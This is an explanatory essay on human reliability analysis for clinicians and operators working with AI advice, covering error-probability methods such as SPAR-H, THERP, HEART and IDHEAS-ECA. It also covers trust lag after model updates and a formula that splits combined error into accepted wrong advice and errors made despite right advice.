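# Human error rates for AI-assisted work when the AI model changes

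## Human error rates for work done with AI advice

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to err in a defined task. Safety analysts use it mostly in industries where a mistake can lead to a major accident. The field arguably began with Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, who developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in the 1960s and, with a co-author, published the full version for nuclear power plant control rooms in 1983. Analysts still cite its numbers, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, even in industries and for equipment that Swain never studied.

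Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. They warn that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper reasons a system failed, so the percentages are somewhat suspect.

An HRA estimate holds for a task under stated conditions. When a person works from an AI system's recommendation, the system is one of those conditions, and its owner can change it after the analyst has finished measuring. Skogstad and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using established methods on such work, because an AI system has to learn and change for users to get its full capabilities, and any analysis of how people interact with it is then "quickly outdated".

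### The human error probability

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP). Swain and Guttmann (1980), in the draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, define it as the probability that an error will occur when a person performs a given task. Where somebody has kept records, the estimate is a simple ratio, which Hanover College's *Error*, a psychology teaching page, writes as:

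HEP = number of errors / number of opportunities for the error

If a technician labels 4,000 blood samples and an audit finds 12 wrong labels, the HEP for labelling a sample at that bench with that printer is 12/4,000, or 0.003.

"Error" here has Swain and Guttmann's meaning, an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and it implies no blame. All 12 wrong labels count as errors, including any that a colleague caught in time. Swain and Guttmann also separate errors that come mainly from the design of the work, such as a confusing form or two controls with near-identical labels, from errors that come mainly from the individual. They hold that the first kind is far more common in a well-defined work situation.

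The HEP then goes into a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how a system can fail and how often. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, what the consequences are, and how likely it is. Analysts use diagrams to show what can go wrong. An event tree starts with an initial fault and branches into possible next events, and a fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. In the NRC's lecture *Human Reliability Analysis*, a person's failure appears in these diagrams as a "human failure event", and the HEP is its probability. The model uses the HEP in calculations the same way it uses the probability that a pump fails to start.

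In the laboratory, a second person compares each label with the request form and misses one wrong label in ten. The chance that a given sample goes forward with a wrong label is 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. At 50,000 samples a year, that makes 15 wrongly labelled samples. If the technician's HEP were really 0.006, it would make 30, and a hospital that had accepted 15 as tolerable might not accept 30. Any mistake in the HEP passes straight through to the final figure. (The 0.1 has to be the checker's miss rate on samples that really do have wrong labels. If whatever misled the technician also misleads the checker, a figure from ordinary conditions will be too low.)

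The NRC distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a human error probability (HEP). The first is chance, which the HEP itself expresses. A technician with a true error rate of 0.003 will mislabel some samples, but nobody can predict which ones. The second is doubt about whether 0.003 is the right rate. The estimate is based on only twelve errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0052. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for later changes in the laboratory, such as a different printer.

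Even those 12 errors, counted in the actual task, are better evidence than most analysts have. Swain and Guttmann admitted that most of the HEPs in their handbook were extrapolations from loosely related data or their own best judgement, and called this "a regrettable state of affairs". Later tests of HRA methods gave mixed results. In the international study that the NRC lecture describes, 13 teams of analysts predicted, without seeing the results, how 14 crews of reactor operators would perform in a simulator. The teams' HEPs varied widely, and many of their rankings did not match how hard the tasks turned out to be.

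An observed error rate applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured. The NRC treats human error probability (HEP) as a function of the task, the scenario leading up to it, and the influences on performance. These influences, usually called "performance shaping factors", are conditions such as training or interface quality that a method uses to raise or lower a base error probability. If the task, scenario, or influences change, the old rate no longer describes the current situation.

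### A hospital reader and an AI flag

In a hospital, for example, a clinician called a reader examines medical scans and reports whether each one shows signs of disease. AI software first flags each scan as suspicious or clear. The reader sees the scan and the flag together, and either accepts the flag or overrides it by reporting the opposite. Later evidence, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, shows which answer was right.

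Each scan is one opportunity for error, and each wrong final report is one error. If the software marks a diseased scan as clear and the reader accepts this, the analyst records a human error, even though the software was wrong first. This is consistent with Swain and Guttmann's definition of human error, which does not assign blame. The software's output is part of the work situation, as a badly printed form would be, so they would look for the cause of the reader's error in the design of the work before looking at the person.

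The resulting HEP describes the reader and the software together. It differs from the software's own error rate because the reader overrides some flags, and from the reader's unaided error rate because the flags change some reports. To work out the HEP, an analyst who knows either rate still needs to know how the reader responds to the flags.

The hospital needs the number for its risk assessment for the same reason that the laboratory needed its 0.003. In one scenario, a patient has a disease, the reader reports the scan as clear, and no later check catches the mistake before the disease advances. In another, a healthy patient has an unnecessary invasive test. The consequences differ enough that a careful analyst might keep separate HEPs for scans with and without disease.

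### Trust, reliance and learned trust

How the reader responds to a flag depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, which may be a machine, to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, so a reader who accepts the flag relies on it whether or not they trust it.

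Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Experience and information produce beliefs, for instance that the software seldom misses a large tumour. Beliefs produce an attitude, and trust is one such attitude. The attitude leads to an intention to accept the software's flag, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and they list workload and self-confidence among the other influences on reliance. A tired reader at the end of a shift may accept flags that she half doubts because overriding them means more paperwork. A reader who is very confident in her own judgement may override software that she thinks is good.

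Trust and reliance also have to be measured differently. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) recorded both in a laboratory task where people judged drinking glasses as good or faulty with advice from an automatic monitor. They measured reliance by noting whether the person followed the advice on each glass, but to measure trust they had to ask for a rating on a seven-point scale after every decision. A hospital can get reliance data from its records at almost no cost, but it will rarely have trust ratings. Even the reliance data is imperfect, since someone who would have reached the same conclusion alone can agree with the AI without relying on it.

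Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefit. Resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, bears more directly on a changing AI system. When resolution is poor, a large change in the automation's capability produces only a small change in trust.

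So where does a reader's trust come from? Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, went through 101 papers, with 127 experiments in which people worked with an automated system toward some goal, and sorted the sources of variation into three layers. Yu and colleagues summarise them:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality.
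- Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as the difficulty of the task, the workload, the perceived risk and even mood.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it exists before first use, from reputation or brand. The rest develops during use, as the person sees how reliable and predictable the system is.

A new version of the software doesn't change the first layer, so a reader who is wary of machines in general stays wary. The second layer may shift a little if the new version adds work or makes the screen harder to follow. The problem is the third layer, particularly the part that comes from use, which is called "learned trust" from here on. A reader who has seen thousands of flags from one version has learned how often that version is right, and perhaps also where it tends to go wrong. When the version changes, the reader still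 has the beliefs formed on the old one. Trust lag is the number of cases, or the time, by which the reader's belief about accuracy trails a change in accuracy.

### Three ways the advice can change

The advice can change because the developer retrains the model, someone alters it without telling its users, or the scans themselves change.

Retraining means fitting the model again on new data, either from scratch or by further training the existing model (fine-tuning). Developers usually do it to repair or improve performance, but it doesn't always work. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites work in which additional training data lowered overall accuracy, and other work in which merely changing the order of the training data substantially altered the final model. It gives the example of a doctor who receives one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update,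 a different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily the correct one.

Hatherley sorts updating practice into conventional, dynamic and continuous. In conventional updating, the developer makes occasional updates when somebody notices a problem. In dynamic updating, the developer monitors performance all the time but still issues updates one by one. In continuous updating, new data feeds back into the model on an ongoing basis. Conventional and dynamic updating give an analyst a date on which one version replaced another, so she can sort the hospital's records into before and after, but continuous updating may give her no such date. If two hospitals buy the same product and each has it updated on local data, the two copies become different, and a human error probability from one hospital may not apply to the other.

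A silent update is a change to a deployed model that its users are not told about. It may involve retraining, or just a new threshold for how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. Readers who know about a change can be more careful for a while, but those who don't will go on treating the flags as they did before. Even with notice, a reader told only that version 2 is live doesn't know which scans to check more carefully. Hatherley's main concern is update opacity, his term for when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

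In a distribution shift, the cases change while the model stays the same. This can alter advice accuracy, the share of cases in which the recommendation is correct, because a model may do well on the sort of scan it was trained on and badly on others. Hatherley, who uses the near-synonym "dataset shift", describes several ways this happens in medicine. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring a different pattern of disease. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading people to seek a test they otherwise wouldn't have sought. The model's version number would stay the same in each of these examples, so an analyst couldn't use it to detect the shift.

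The routes can overlap. Retraining is the usual remedy for distribution shift, so a hospital may go through a slow decline in the old model's accuracy and then a sudden change when the new one arrives. If the vendor releases the new model without notice, the retraining is also a silent update. An analyst who sees more wrong reports than she expected may have trouble telling which of these is the cause.

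### The old estimate and the new version

The hospital analyst obtained the reader's HEP by counting wrong reports over a set of scans. The readers she counted were using flags from version 1 of the software and had already worked with it for some time. The hospital now runs version 2. The written task description has not changed, including the screen and the choice between accepting and overriding a flag, and the risk assessment still contains the old HEP.

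An error rate measured while a reader worked with version 1 of an AI model may not hold for version 2, even if version 2 is more accurate. The reader's habits formed around version 1, and version 2 may make mistakes on scans the reader has stopped checking. A less accurate version 2 might not raise the error rate much, since an alert reader might override most of the additional wrong flags. An evaluator could keep the old estimate, widen its uncertainty bounds, or measure again. Measuring again takes readers' time and a new set of scans with known answers, and a vendor that updates often could have version 3 in place before the evaluator has finished.

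## What human reliability methods hold fixed

The hospital analyst had wrong reports to count. Analysts at nuclear and chemical plants have no such count for most of the accidents they worry about, so they estimate the HEP with a published method instead. Skogstad and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts with a standard value for the type of task and adjusts it for the conditions people work in. The analyst gives each condition one rating, which applies to the whole task until someone redoes the analysis. This simplification is reasonable for a control panel that stays the same between analyses, but less so for advice from an AI model that the vendor replaces in that time.

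### A diagnosis step in SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which the NRC published in 2005, is among the simplest methods to follow on paper. The NRC's guidance for its own risk analysts has five steps. The analyst decides whether the failure is in diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, multiplies, corrects for dependence on any earlier failure, and checks the result against a minimum value.

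Diagnosis here means working out what is going on and what to do about it, and it has a base HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying the decision out, with a base of 0.001. There are eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and a "nominal" rating has a multiplier of 1, so it changes nothing. The calculation is:

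HEP = base value × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

For the scan reader, diagnosis is deciding whether the scan shows disease, and action is entering the report. (The 0.01 comes from nuclear work and is not an estimate of how often radiologists err. It serves here only to show the arithmetic.) Suppose the analyst rates seven of the factors nominal, which leaves the interface. SPAR-H has four levels for it in diagnosis, with these results:

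- Good, multiplier 0.5: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- Nominal, multiplier 1: 0.01
- Poor, multiplier 10: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- Missing or misleading, multiplier 50: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

Over 10,000 scans a year, the top rating gives 50 wrong reports and the bottom one gives 5,000.

If an AI flag is right on 95 scans in 100, it is unclear which SPAR-H rating it should get. On those 95 scans the screen is clear and the flag helps, which fits "good". On the other five the flag is "misleading". "Nominal" and "poor" lie between these two ratings, but neither corresponds to 95% accuracy. Next month's version may be right on 97 scans, or on 91, and the analyst would have no reason within SPAR-H to change the rating. Well before AI advice was an issue, practising analysts complained about having to fit everything about an interface into one level. An analyst could keep separate figures for scans with right and wrong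 advice, but SPAR-H has no place to put them.

Experience causes a different problem, because the factor's definition doesn't settle whether it means experience of reading scans or of using this software. A reader with a lot of experience gets a multiplier of 0.5, which lowers the 0.005 to 0.0025. One with less than six months gets a multiplier of 10, which raises it to 0.05. If experience means reading scans, the arrival of version 2 changes nothing. If it means using this software, every reader starts again with none, and a vendor that updates monthly will keep them all in the "low" category for good. For a very experienced reader, the two interpretations give error rates that differ by a factor of 20.

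Bad ratings can also multiply past 1, which no probability can do. With a poor interface (10), low experience (10) and high stress (2), the product is 0.01 × 200 = 2. When three or more ratings are worse than nominal, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a corrected formula, where M is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

This gives 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction keeps the probability below 1, but it doesn't address whether "poor" was the right description of the flag.

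### Advice as an instrument, a colleague or a condition

In THERP, Swain's older method, the analyst breaks the task into smaller steps, looks up an HEP for each in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The HEP for skipping an item on a written checklist with boxes to tick is 0.001 if the list has up to ten items and 0.003 if it is longer. An analyst could treat AI advice as another display that a person might misread, but that would cover only misreadings of the AI's flag, not cases where the person reads a wrong flag correctly and believes it.

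THERP's treatment of dependence comes closer. It covers the way one failure makes the next more likely, including failures by two different people, such as an operator and the colleague who checks the work. With N as the HEP when nothing has gone wrong beforehand, the HEP after an earlier failure is:

- Zero dependence: N
- Low: (1 + 19N) / 20
- Moderate: (1 + 6N) / 7
- High: (1 + N) / 2
- Complete: 1

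SPAR-H uses the same equations. Suppose an analyst treats the software as a colleague who has just missed a tumour, and the reader alone would miss it once in 100 times. The probability that the reader also misses it is then about 0.06 with low dependence, 0.15 with moderate and 0.5 with high. These figures are more believable for a person looking at a wrong flag. But the analyst again chooses the level of dependence, and here that choice is a guess about how closely the reader follows the software. As a reader learns to trust the software, she can move from "low" to "high" over a year without any change to the written task. In 2024, Skogstad and colleagues considered putting AI under a factor for teamwork if people start to treat a system more like a person than like software, but they thought this "seems like science fiction at the moment".

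HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from a short list of generic tasks. The analyst picks the nearest match and then a few "error-producing conditions", HEART's name for performance shaping factors. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

HEP = generic value × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × … for each condition

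One generic task, responding correctly to a system command when an automated supervisory system accurately interprets the system's state, seems to fit AI advice well. Its value is 0.00002. Among the conditions, unreliable instrumentation has a multiplier of 1.6 and operator inexperience a multiplier of 3. If the first applies in full and the second at half strength, the HEP is 0.00002 × 1.6 × 2 = 0.000064, or about one error in 16,000 responses.

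That figure makes no sense for a reader whose flags are wrong on one scan in 20, because the generic value applies only to "accurate" automation. The condition that might correct the figure is also limited, because Williams defined it as instrumentation unreliable enough for people to notice, and people don't notice when a silent update makes the flags slightly worse.

The newest of the four methods offers the best way to account for advice quality. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes five ways in which a person or crew can fail mentally: in detecting something, understanding it, deciding, carrying out the action, or coordinating between teams. The analyst chooses the ones that the task could involve and gives each an HEP. Three of the 20 performance shaping factors set the base value: how familiar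 the scenario is, how complex the task is, and whether the information is available and reliable. The other 17 have weights that raise the base. These weights are added, whereas SPAR-H's multipliers are multiplied together. For example, weights of 3 and 2 make the base 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4 times larger, compared with 6 times in SPAR-H.

The total then has two parts. Pc is the probability of failing for mental reasons given enough time, and Pt is the probability that time runs out:

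HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Made-up values of 0.004 for detection, 0.01 for understanding and 0.002 for decision combine to a Pc of about 0.016, and with a Pt of 0.005 the HEP is about 0.021. Flag quality would enter the base value through information reliability, and a reader's confusion about why a flag appeared could enter through a separate factor for how transparent the system is to its users. This is clearly better than stretching the word "interface". But the analyst still assesses reliability for the scenario as it stood when somebody described it.

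The NRC has begun to use IDHEAS-ECA and is looking into using it instead of SPAR-H to assess events and degraded conditions at plants. It also notes that the HEPs already in its standard plant models are industry averages. Such averages are defensible when plants have similar procedures and training, but they would be harder to defend for hospitals whose copies of one product have come to differ.

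### Why the analysis goes out of date

Skogstad and colleagues find three obstacles to adding an AI system to any of these calculations. The methods use fixed categories for task types and conditions, and anything outside those categories is hard to include. Analysts are unlikely to understand the whole system or how it will affect its users, since a model with billions of parameters may produce kinds of error nobody foresaw. And if a system keeps learning, any analysis of it soon becomes outdated.

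The lack of suitable categories is the easiest problem to deal with. The paper suggests using the existing factors for the interface, task complexity or training, with the acknowledged weakness that nobody set those values with AI in mind. Its preferred solution is new task types and factors. Not understanding the system is a harder problem, but an old one in a milder form, because few operators understand everything about a reactor's control logic either. The analyst's job changes because her estimates go out of date when the AI model changes. Better categories or a better understanding of version 1 improve her estimate only for version 1.

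Xiao and colleagues (2025) count the same property as an advantage. They expect AI that monitors operators to predict errors more accurately over time because it keeps learning from operational data. They may well be right about that use, but the learning that makes the product attractive also undermines the HEP, and an analyst will seldom persuade the owner to switch it off.

*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) shows how human reliability methods can leave out the automation. It analyzes the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019. One of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the nose and the airflow failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the other never read above 15.3 degrees. The automatic trim software used only the failed sensor, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down.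 The pilots' training had not covered that software.

The two authors used Phoenix, a more recent HRA method, to give each crew failure a probability, which they raised for poor conditions. The base probability of operating the control column wrongly was 0.00029, and high stress and degraded attention raised it to 0.0008. These figures cover the crew's failures but not the chance that the software would act on bad data, and the authors leave failure modes and error probabilities for AI systems to future work. The trim software was not a learning system, and it was the same program on the day of the crash as on the day before, so it is a much easier case than a regularly updated model. The authors also had accident reports to work from, and as Skogstad's group notes, AI is far simpler to include when the analyst already knows how every system behaved.

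### What the methods' defenders can say

The simplest defence of these methods is that a human error probability (HEP) was always conditional. The reader's error rate of 0.005 was for a diagnosis with a good interface and all other conditions nominal. If the interface gets worse, the analyst changes the rating and recalculates. On this view, an AI update is another change in conditions, which the methods can already handle.

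That reasoning is logically correct, but it requires the analyst to know that the conditions have changed. A hospital will have a record of replacing its monitors, but it may have no record of a vendor changing a threshold on the vendor's own servers, and the old HEP will look as valid as before.

Under US federal regulations, the holder of a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, must maintain its probabilistic risk assessment and upgrade it every four years. A plant that uses risk results to decide how strictly to treat its equipment must also review changes to the plant and its operating practices, and update the assessment where needed, at least once every two refuelling outages (usually every three to four years). *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a precedent on the human side, in work sponsored by the regulator that treats new technology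 as a change in the human role for reviewers to consider before deployment.

This is good evidence that people can keep a risk model current, but only some of it applies to AI-assisted work. A nuclear plant changes slowly. Engineers document and approve each modification, and operators train on it beforehand, so upgrading the risk model every four years suits that pace. An AI model updated monthly would go through about 48 versions in that time. A hospital using one would still need to maintain its risk model, but with upgrades only every four years, the risk model would be out of date most of the time.

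Analysts still use THERP's 1983 numbers well outside nuclear control rooms, which Skogstad's group take as a sign that worry about validity in changed conditions is nothing new. Long use is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because most plants have too few accidents to show that an HEP was off by a factor of five. It does show that many of the numbers describe things people keep doing in much the same way, such as skipping a line in a checklist. These methods are also coarse. A step from "nominal" to "poor" multiplies the HEP by 10, so a fall in advice accuracy from 95% to 94% would not change the result, and perhaps it should not.

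### Which assumptions fail

The assumption that fails most plainly is that the quality of advice stays constant. Stein reports a randomized study in which clinicians in 13 US states worked through written patient cases. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points over baseline, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. The quality of the advice alone therefore changed accuracy by more than 14 points. When the biased model also explained its advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline. The bias was deliberate, so an ordinary model update will probably do less harm, but an analyst could not have distinguished the two groups from a description of the clinicians' task.

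The assumption of settled experience also fails, partly because experience can make people less reliable, which the older methods don't allow for. In SPAR-H, more experience can only lower the HEP. But when advice is usually right, experience can teach a person not to check it. Stein calls this learned carelessness and gives the example of a review aid that is 95% accurate, whose worst failures may come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Skogstad's group describe a similar drift, in which people remain formally in charge while their skills and attention fade, and say that such gradual change is hard to quantify. If they are right, an HEP from a reader's second month with the software is a poor guide to her second year, even if the vendor never changes the model.

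Stein's evidence for this comes mostly from medicine, aviation and military systems. Stein says direct evidence from nuclear safety review is still limited because few people have used AI there. Much of the research also concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes.

There is too little evidence to set a multiplier for this effect, but its likely direction is clear enough that an analyst shouldn't take the credit SPAR-H allows for long experience with the software.

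Whether a hospital knows its configuration depends on its contract with the vendor. A hospital that runs a fixed version of the model on its own machines and chooses when to update it knows its configuration about as well as a power plant does, but one that sends scans to a vendor's servers may not. The configuration also includes the mix of patients, which can change even when the version doesn't.

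Much of an existing assessment still holds when the model changes. The reader enters her report on the same form whichever model version produced the flag, so the action half of the SPAR-H calculation stays at 0.001 even if the diagnosis half rises from 0.005 to 0.1. Tiredness and interruptions still cause slips, and the HEP for skipping a checklist item doesn't depend on the model's training data. An analyst updating an assessment can therefore mark the steps where someone uses the model's advice and leave the rest unchanged. In many assessments, only a handful of the dozens of steps will need marking.

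### What to record beside the number

IDHEAS-ECA analysts already fill in a worksheet on the context of each task. The NRC tells them to note, among other things, equipment with a history of unreliable performance, temporary system arrangements and staff who are standing in for others. It warns that two failures that look alike can have different HEPs because of differences in how the analysts defined them. For work done with AI advice, five more entries would let a later analyst see whether an HEP still applies. Here is how the hospital's might look, with invented details:

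| Entry | Scan readers, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 1, with the vendor's build number; in use 3 January 2024 to 30 August 2025 |
| Thresholds | Software flags a scan as suspicious at a score of 0.30 or above |
| Case mix | 6,000 scans, 7% with disease; two makes of scanner |
| User experience | Nine readers, with 4 to 19 months on version 1 |
| Feedback received | Biopsy results for suspicious scans after about three weeks; nothing on scans reported clear unless the patient returns |

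The threshold needs its own line because a vendor can change it without changing the model. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.20 would make the software flag more scans, miss fewer tumours and raise more false alarms under the same version number.

Case mix matters even when the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose the software flags 90% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones. If 7% of scans show disease, about 58% of its "suspicious" flags are right. If the hospital starts screening a healthier population in which 2% of scans show disease, only about 27% are right. A reader used to the first population would have to override a much larger share of flags to do her job well, and an HEP measured in that population is weak evidence of how well she would do it.

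The range of experience is more useful than the average, because nine readers with about a year each may have the same average as four newcomers and five veterans. It also helps to note who used an earlier version, because they may have brought habits from it.

Feedback is the entry analysts are most likely to leave out, and it affects how fast the readers' learned trust can change. At this hospital, biopsies show the readers when a "suspicious" flag was a false alarm. A tumour that both the software and the reader missed may not come to light for a year, if it ever does. The readers therefore learn about false alarms but hardly at all about misses. An HEP measured here may not hold at a clinic where nobody sends biopsy results back to the readers, even if the clinic runs the same software version on similar patients.

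## Splitting the error rate into parts that can change separately

A hospital's records contain the software's flag, the reader's report and, eventually, the right answer for each scan. An analyst can use them to calculate separate error rates for scans with right and wrong advice. She can divide the wrong reports into those where the reader accepted a wrong flag and those where the reader made an error even though the flag was right. An update may change the two groups by very different amounts.

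### The formula

The calculation needs advice accuracy (a) and two new rates:

- The wrong-advice acceptance rate (c) is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person follows it.
- The right-advice error rate (r) is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person still ends up wrong.

A share 1 − a of the scans carry a wrong flag, and the reader accepts a share c of those, which makes (1 − a)c of all scans. A share a carry a right flag, and the reader gets a share r of those wrong, which adds ar. Every wrong report belongs to exactly one group, so the total error rate E is the sum:

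E = (1 − a)c + ar

E is the HEP for the reader and the software together. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the same equation to cancers missed by people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) with software that marks suspicious features. They noted that false alarms follow an equation of the same form.

The formula assumes a question with two possible answers, so a reader who overrides a wrong flag is right. With more possible answers, someone can reject bad advice and still choose a wrong answer, so c must be redefined as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person ends up wrong for any reason. For a batch of past scans, the formula is true by arithmetic. It becomes a forecast, which can be wrong, when an analyst applies c and r from version 1 to version 2.

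Suppose version 1 is right on 90% of scans, and readers accept 30% of its wrong flags and make errors on 2% of its right ones. In 1,000 scans, readers accept 30 of the 100 wrong flags and make errors on 18 of the 900 right ones. That makes 48 wrong reports, so E is 4.8%.

The same formula can also take this form:

E = r + (1 − a)(c − r)

Even perfect software would leave these readers with an error rate of r, or 2%. Each percentage point of accuracy the software gains lowers their error rate by c − r of a point, or 0.28 in this case. Strigini and colleagues call c − r the "importance index" of the software. They add that "coherence index" may be a safer name, because the value can be high even if the software influenced no one. The readers and the software may fail on the same difficult films.

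Multiplying the software's error rate by the rate at which the reader errs alone assumes that the two fail independently and that the reader looks at the film in the same way whether or not the software has marked it. But a film that is hard for the software may well be hard for a person. Strigini and colleagues considered a model of this kind, in which a cancer is missed only if both the reader and the software miss it, and decided against it.

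### A more accurate version with more errors

The table shows what could happen when version 2 arrives with 95% accuracy. The counts are for 1,000 scans.

| Situation | a | c | r | Wrong flags accepted | Errors despite a right flag | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 4.8% |
| Version 2, same acceptance rate | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 19 | 3.4% |
| Version 2, errors where readers trust it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |

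In the last row, the software makes half as many mistakes as before, but the hospital sends out 11 more wrong reports per 1,000 scans.

c can jump without anyone becoming careless. Suppose version 1 was almost never wrong on routine follow-up scans, so readers stopped checking them closely. Version 2 makes 50 mistakes, 40 of them on follow-up scans. Readers accept 37 of those 40 and 3 of the other 10, the same 30% as before, so c is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Errors like these would lower a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

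The break-even is the value of c at which version 2 produces exactly as many errors as version 1:

0.05c + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.048, so c = 0.58

The update reduces errors if c is below 0.58 and adds errors if c is above it, so readers would have to accept wrong flags almost twice as often as before to cancel the gain. The break-even value of c rises quickly with accuracy. If version 2 were right on more than about 97.1% of scans and r stayed at 0.02, the break-even would be above 1, and the update would help even if readers accepted every wrong flag. A rise in r from 0.02 to about 0.035, with c still at 0.30, would also cancel the gain. This could happen if readers who had seen an embarrassing mistake started to override good flags.

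The 0.80 is hypothetical, but a change in that direction is plausible. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that an update can improve an AI system's own performance but make the person and the system perform worse together. A hospital can't rely on its readers' expertise to prevent this. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices make errors by following imperfect decision aids, and neither training nor instructions prevent these errors.

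### An average over kinds of scan

The hospital has one figure for c, but readers don't treat all scans alike. Suppose some patients have scar tissue from earlier surgery, which makes their scans hard to judge. The software is right on 90% of both scarred and ordinary scans. Readers accept 70% of wrong flags on scarred scans, where they have little other evidence, and 20% on ordinary scans.

Of 1,000 scans, 800 are ordinary and 200 are scarred. The software makes 80 mistakes on the ordinary scans, of which readers accept 16, and 20 on the scarred scans, of which they accept 14. Readers accept 30 of the 100 mistakes, so c is 0.30. The hospital then takes over follow-up for a surgical clinic's patients, and half of the hospital's scans now show scar tissue. In 1,000 scans, the software now makes 50 mistakes on each kind, and readers accept 10 on the ordinary scans and 35 on the scarred ones.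 The average c is now 0.45, and E rises from 4.8% to 6.3%.

Every reader treats each kind of scan as before, and the software's accuracy stays at 90%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the change. The average, c, moved because it weights each kind of scan by its share of the wrong flags. A change in the patients alters those shares, and so does an update that shifts the software's mistakes to different kinds of scan.

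Usually a and r would change as well. Strigini and colleagues give an example with two kinds of cancer, "easy" and "difficult". They describe the values as realistic in order of magnitude, though not taken from a real product. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. When the software misses a cancer, the reader also misses it 18% of the time if it is easy and 90% if it is difficult. When the software marks a cancer, the reader still misses it 14% of the time if it is easy and 40% if it is difficult.

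In a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, these figures give a c of about 0.61 and an overall miss rate of 23.5%. In a clinic where 10% are difficult, c is about 0.46 and the miss rate is 18.9%. Using the trial's value for the clinic would therefore overstate c. Trials also tend to have a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of people have cancer, and Strigini and colleagues warn that this alone may change how readers behave.

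Their example also shows how little an accuracy figure can reveal about the value of an update. They compare two improvements, each of which cuts the software's misses by a factor of ten on one kind of cancer. For the clinic, the results are:

- Improving easy cancers raises the share that the software marks from 89.6% to 95.3%, and the reader's miss rate falls from 18.9% to 18.7%.
- Improving difficult cancers raises the share to only 93.3%, and the miss rate falls to 17.1%.

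The more accurate version of the software barely helps patients. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers with the software's help and 18% without it, so correcting its mistakes on those cancers changes few decisions.

### What a developer's accuracy report can update

A developer can measure a without readers by running the new version on cases with known answers. If the report gives accuracy for each kind of case, the hospital can weight the figures by its own mix of patients. A single overall figure reflects the developer's mix instead.

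The accuracy report can't update c or r, because both describe what people do. Combining the new a with the old c and r gives 3.4% for the hospital's version 2, but the accuracy report would be the same in the case with 5.9%. Measuring c and r requires comparing readers' final reports with the right answers while they work with the new version. This takes longer for c, because only scans with wrong flags count toward it and a better model produces fewer of them.

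Between those two options, an analyst who knows c for each kind of scan can reweight it according to where the new version makes its mistakes. The scarred and ordinary scans above are an example. This requires no new readings, but it assumes that readers still treat each kind of scan as they did. Strigini and colleagues think the assumption suits small changes in the software better than large ones, because readers who notice an improvement may become less attentive. In cancer screening, though, misses by the software are so rare that readers may not notice a change in their rate at all. (Why people's trust trails a change in accuracy is a question of its own.)

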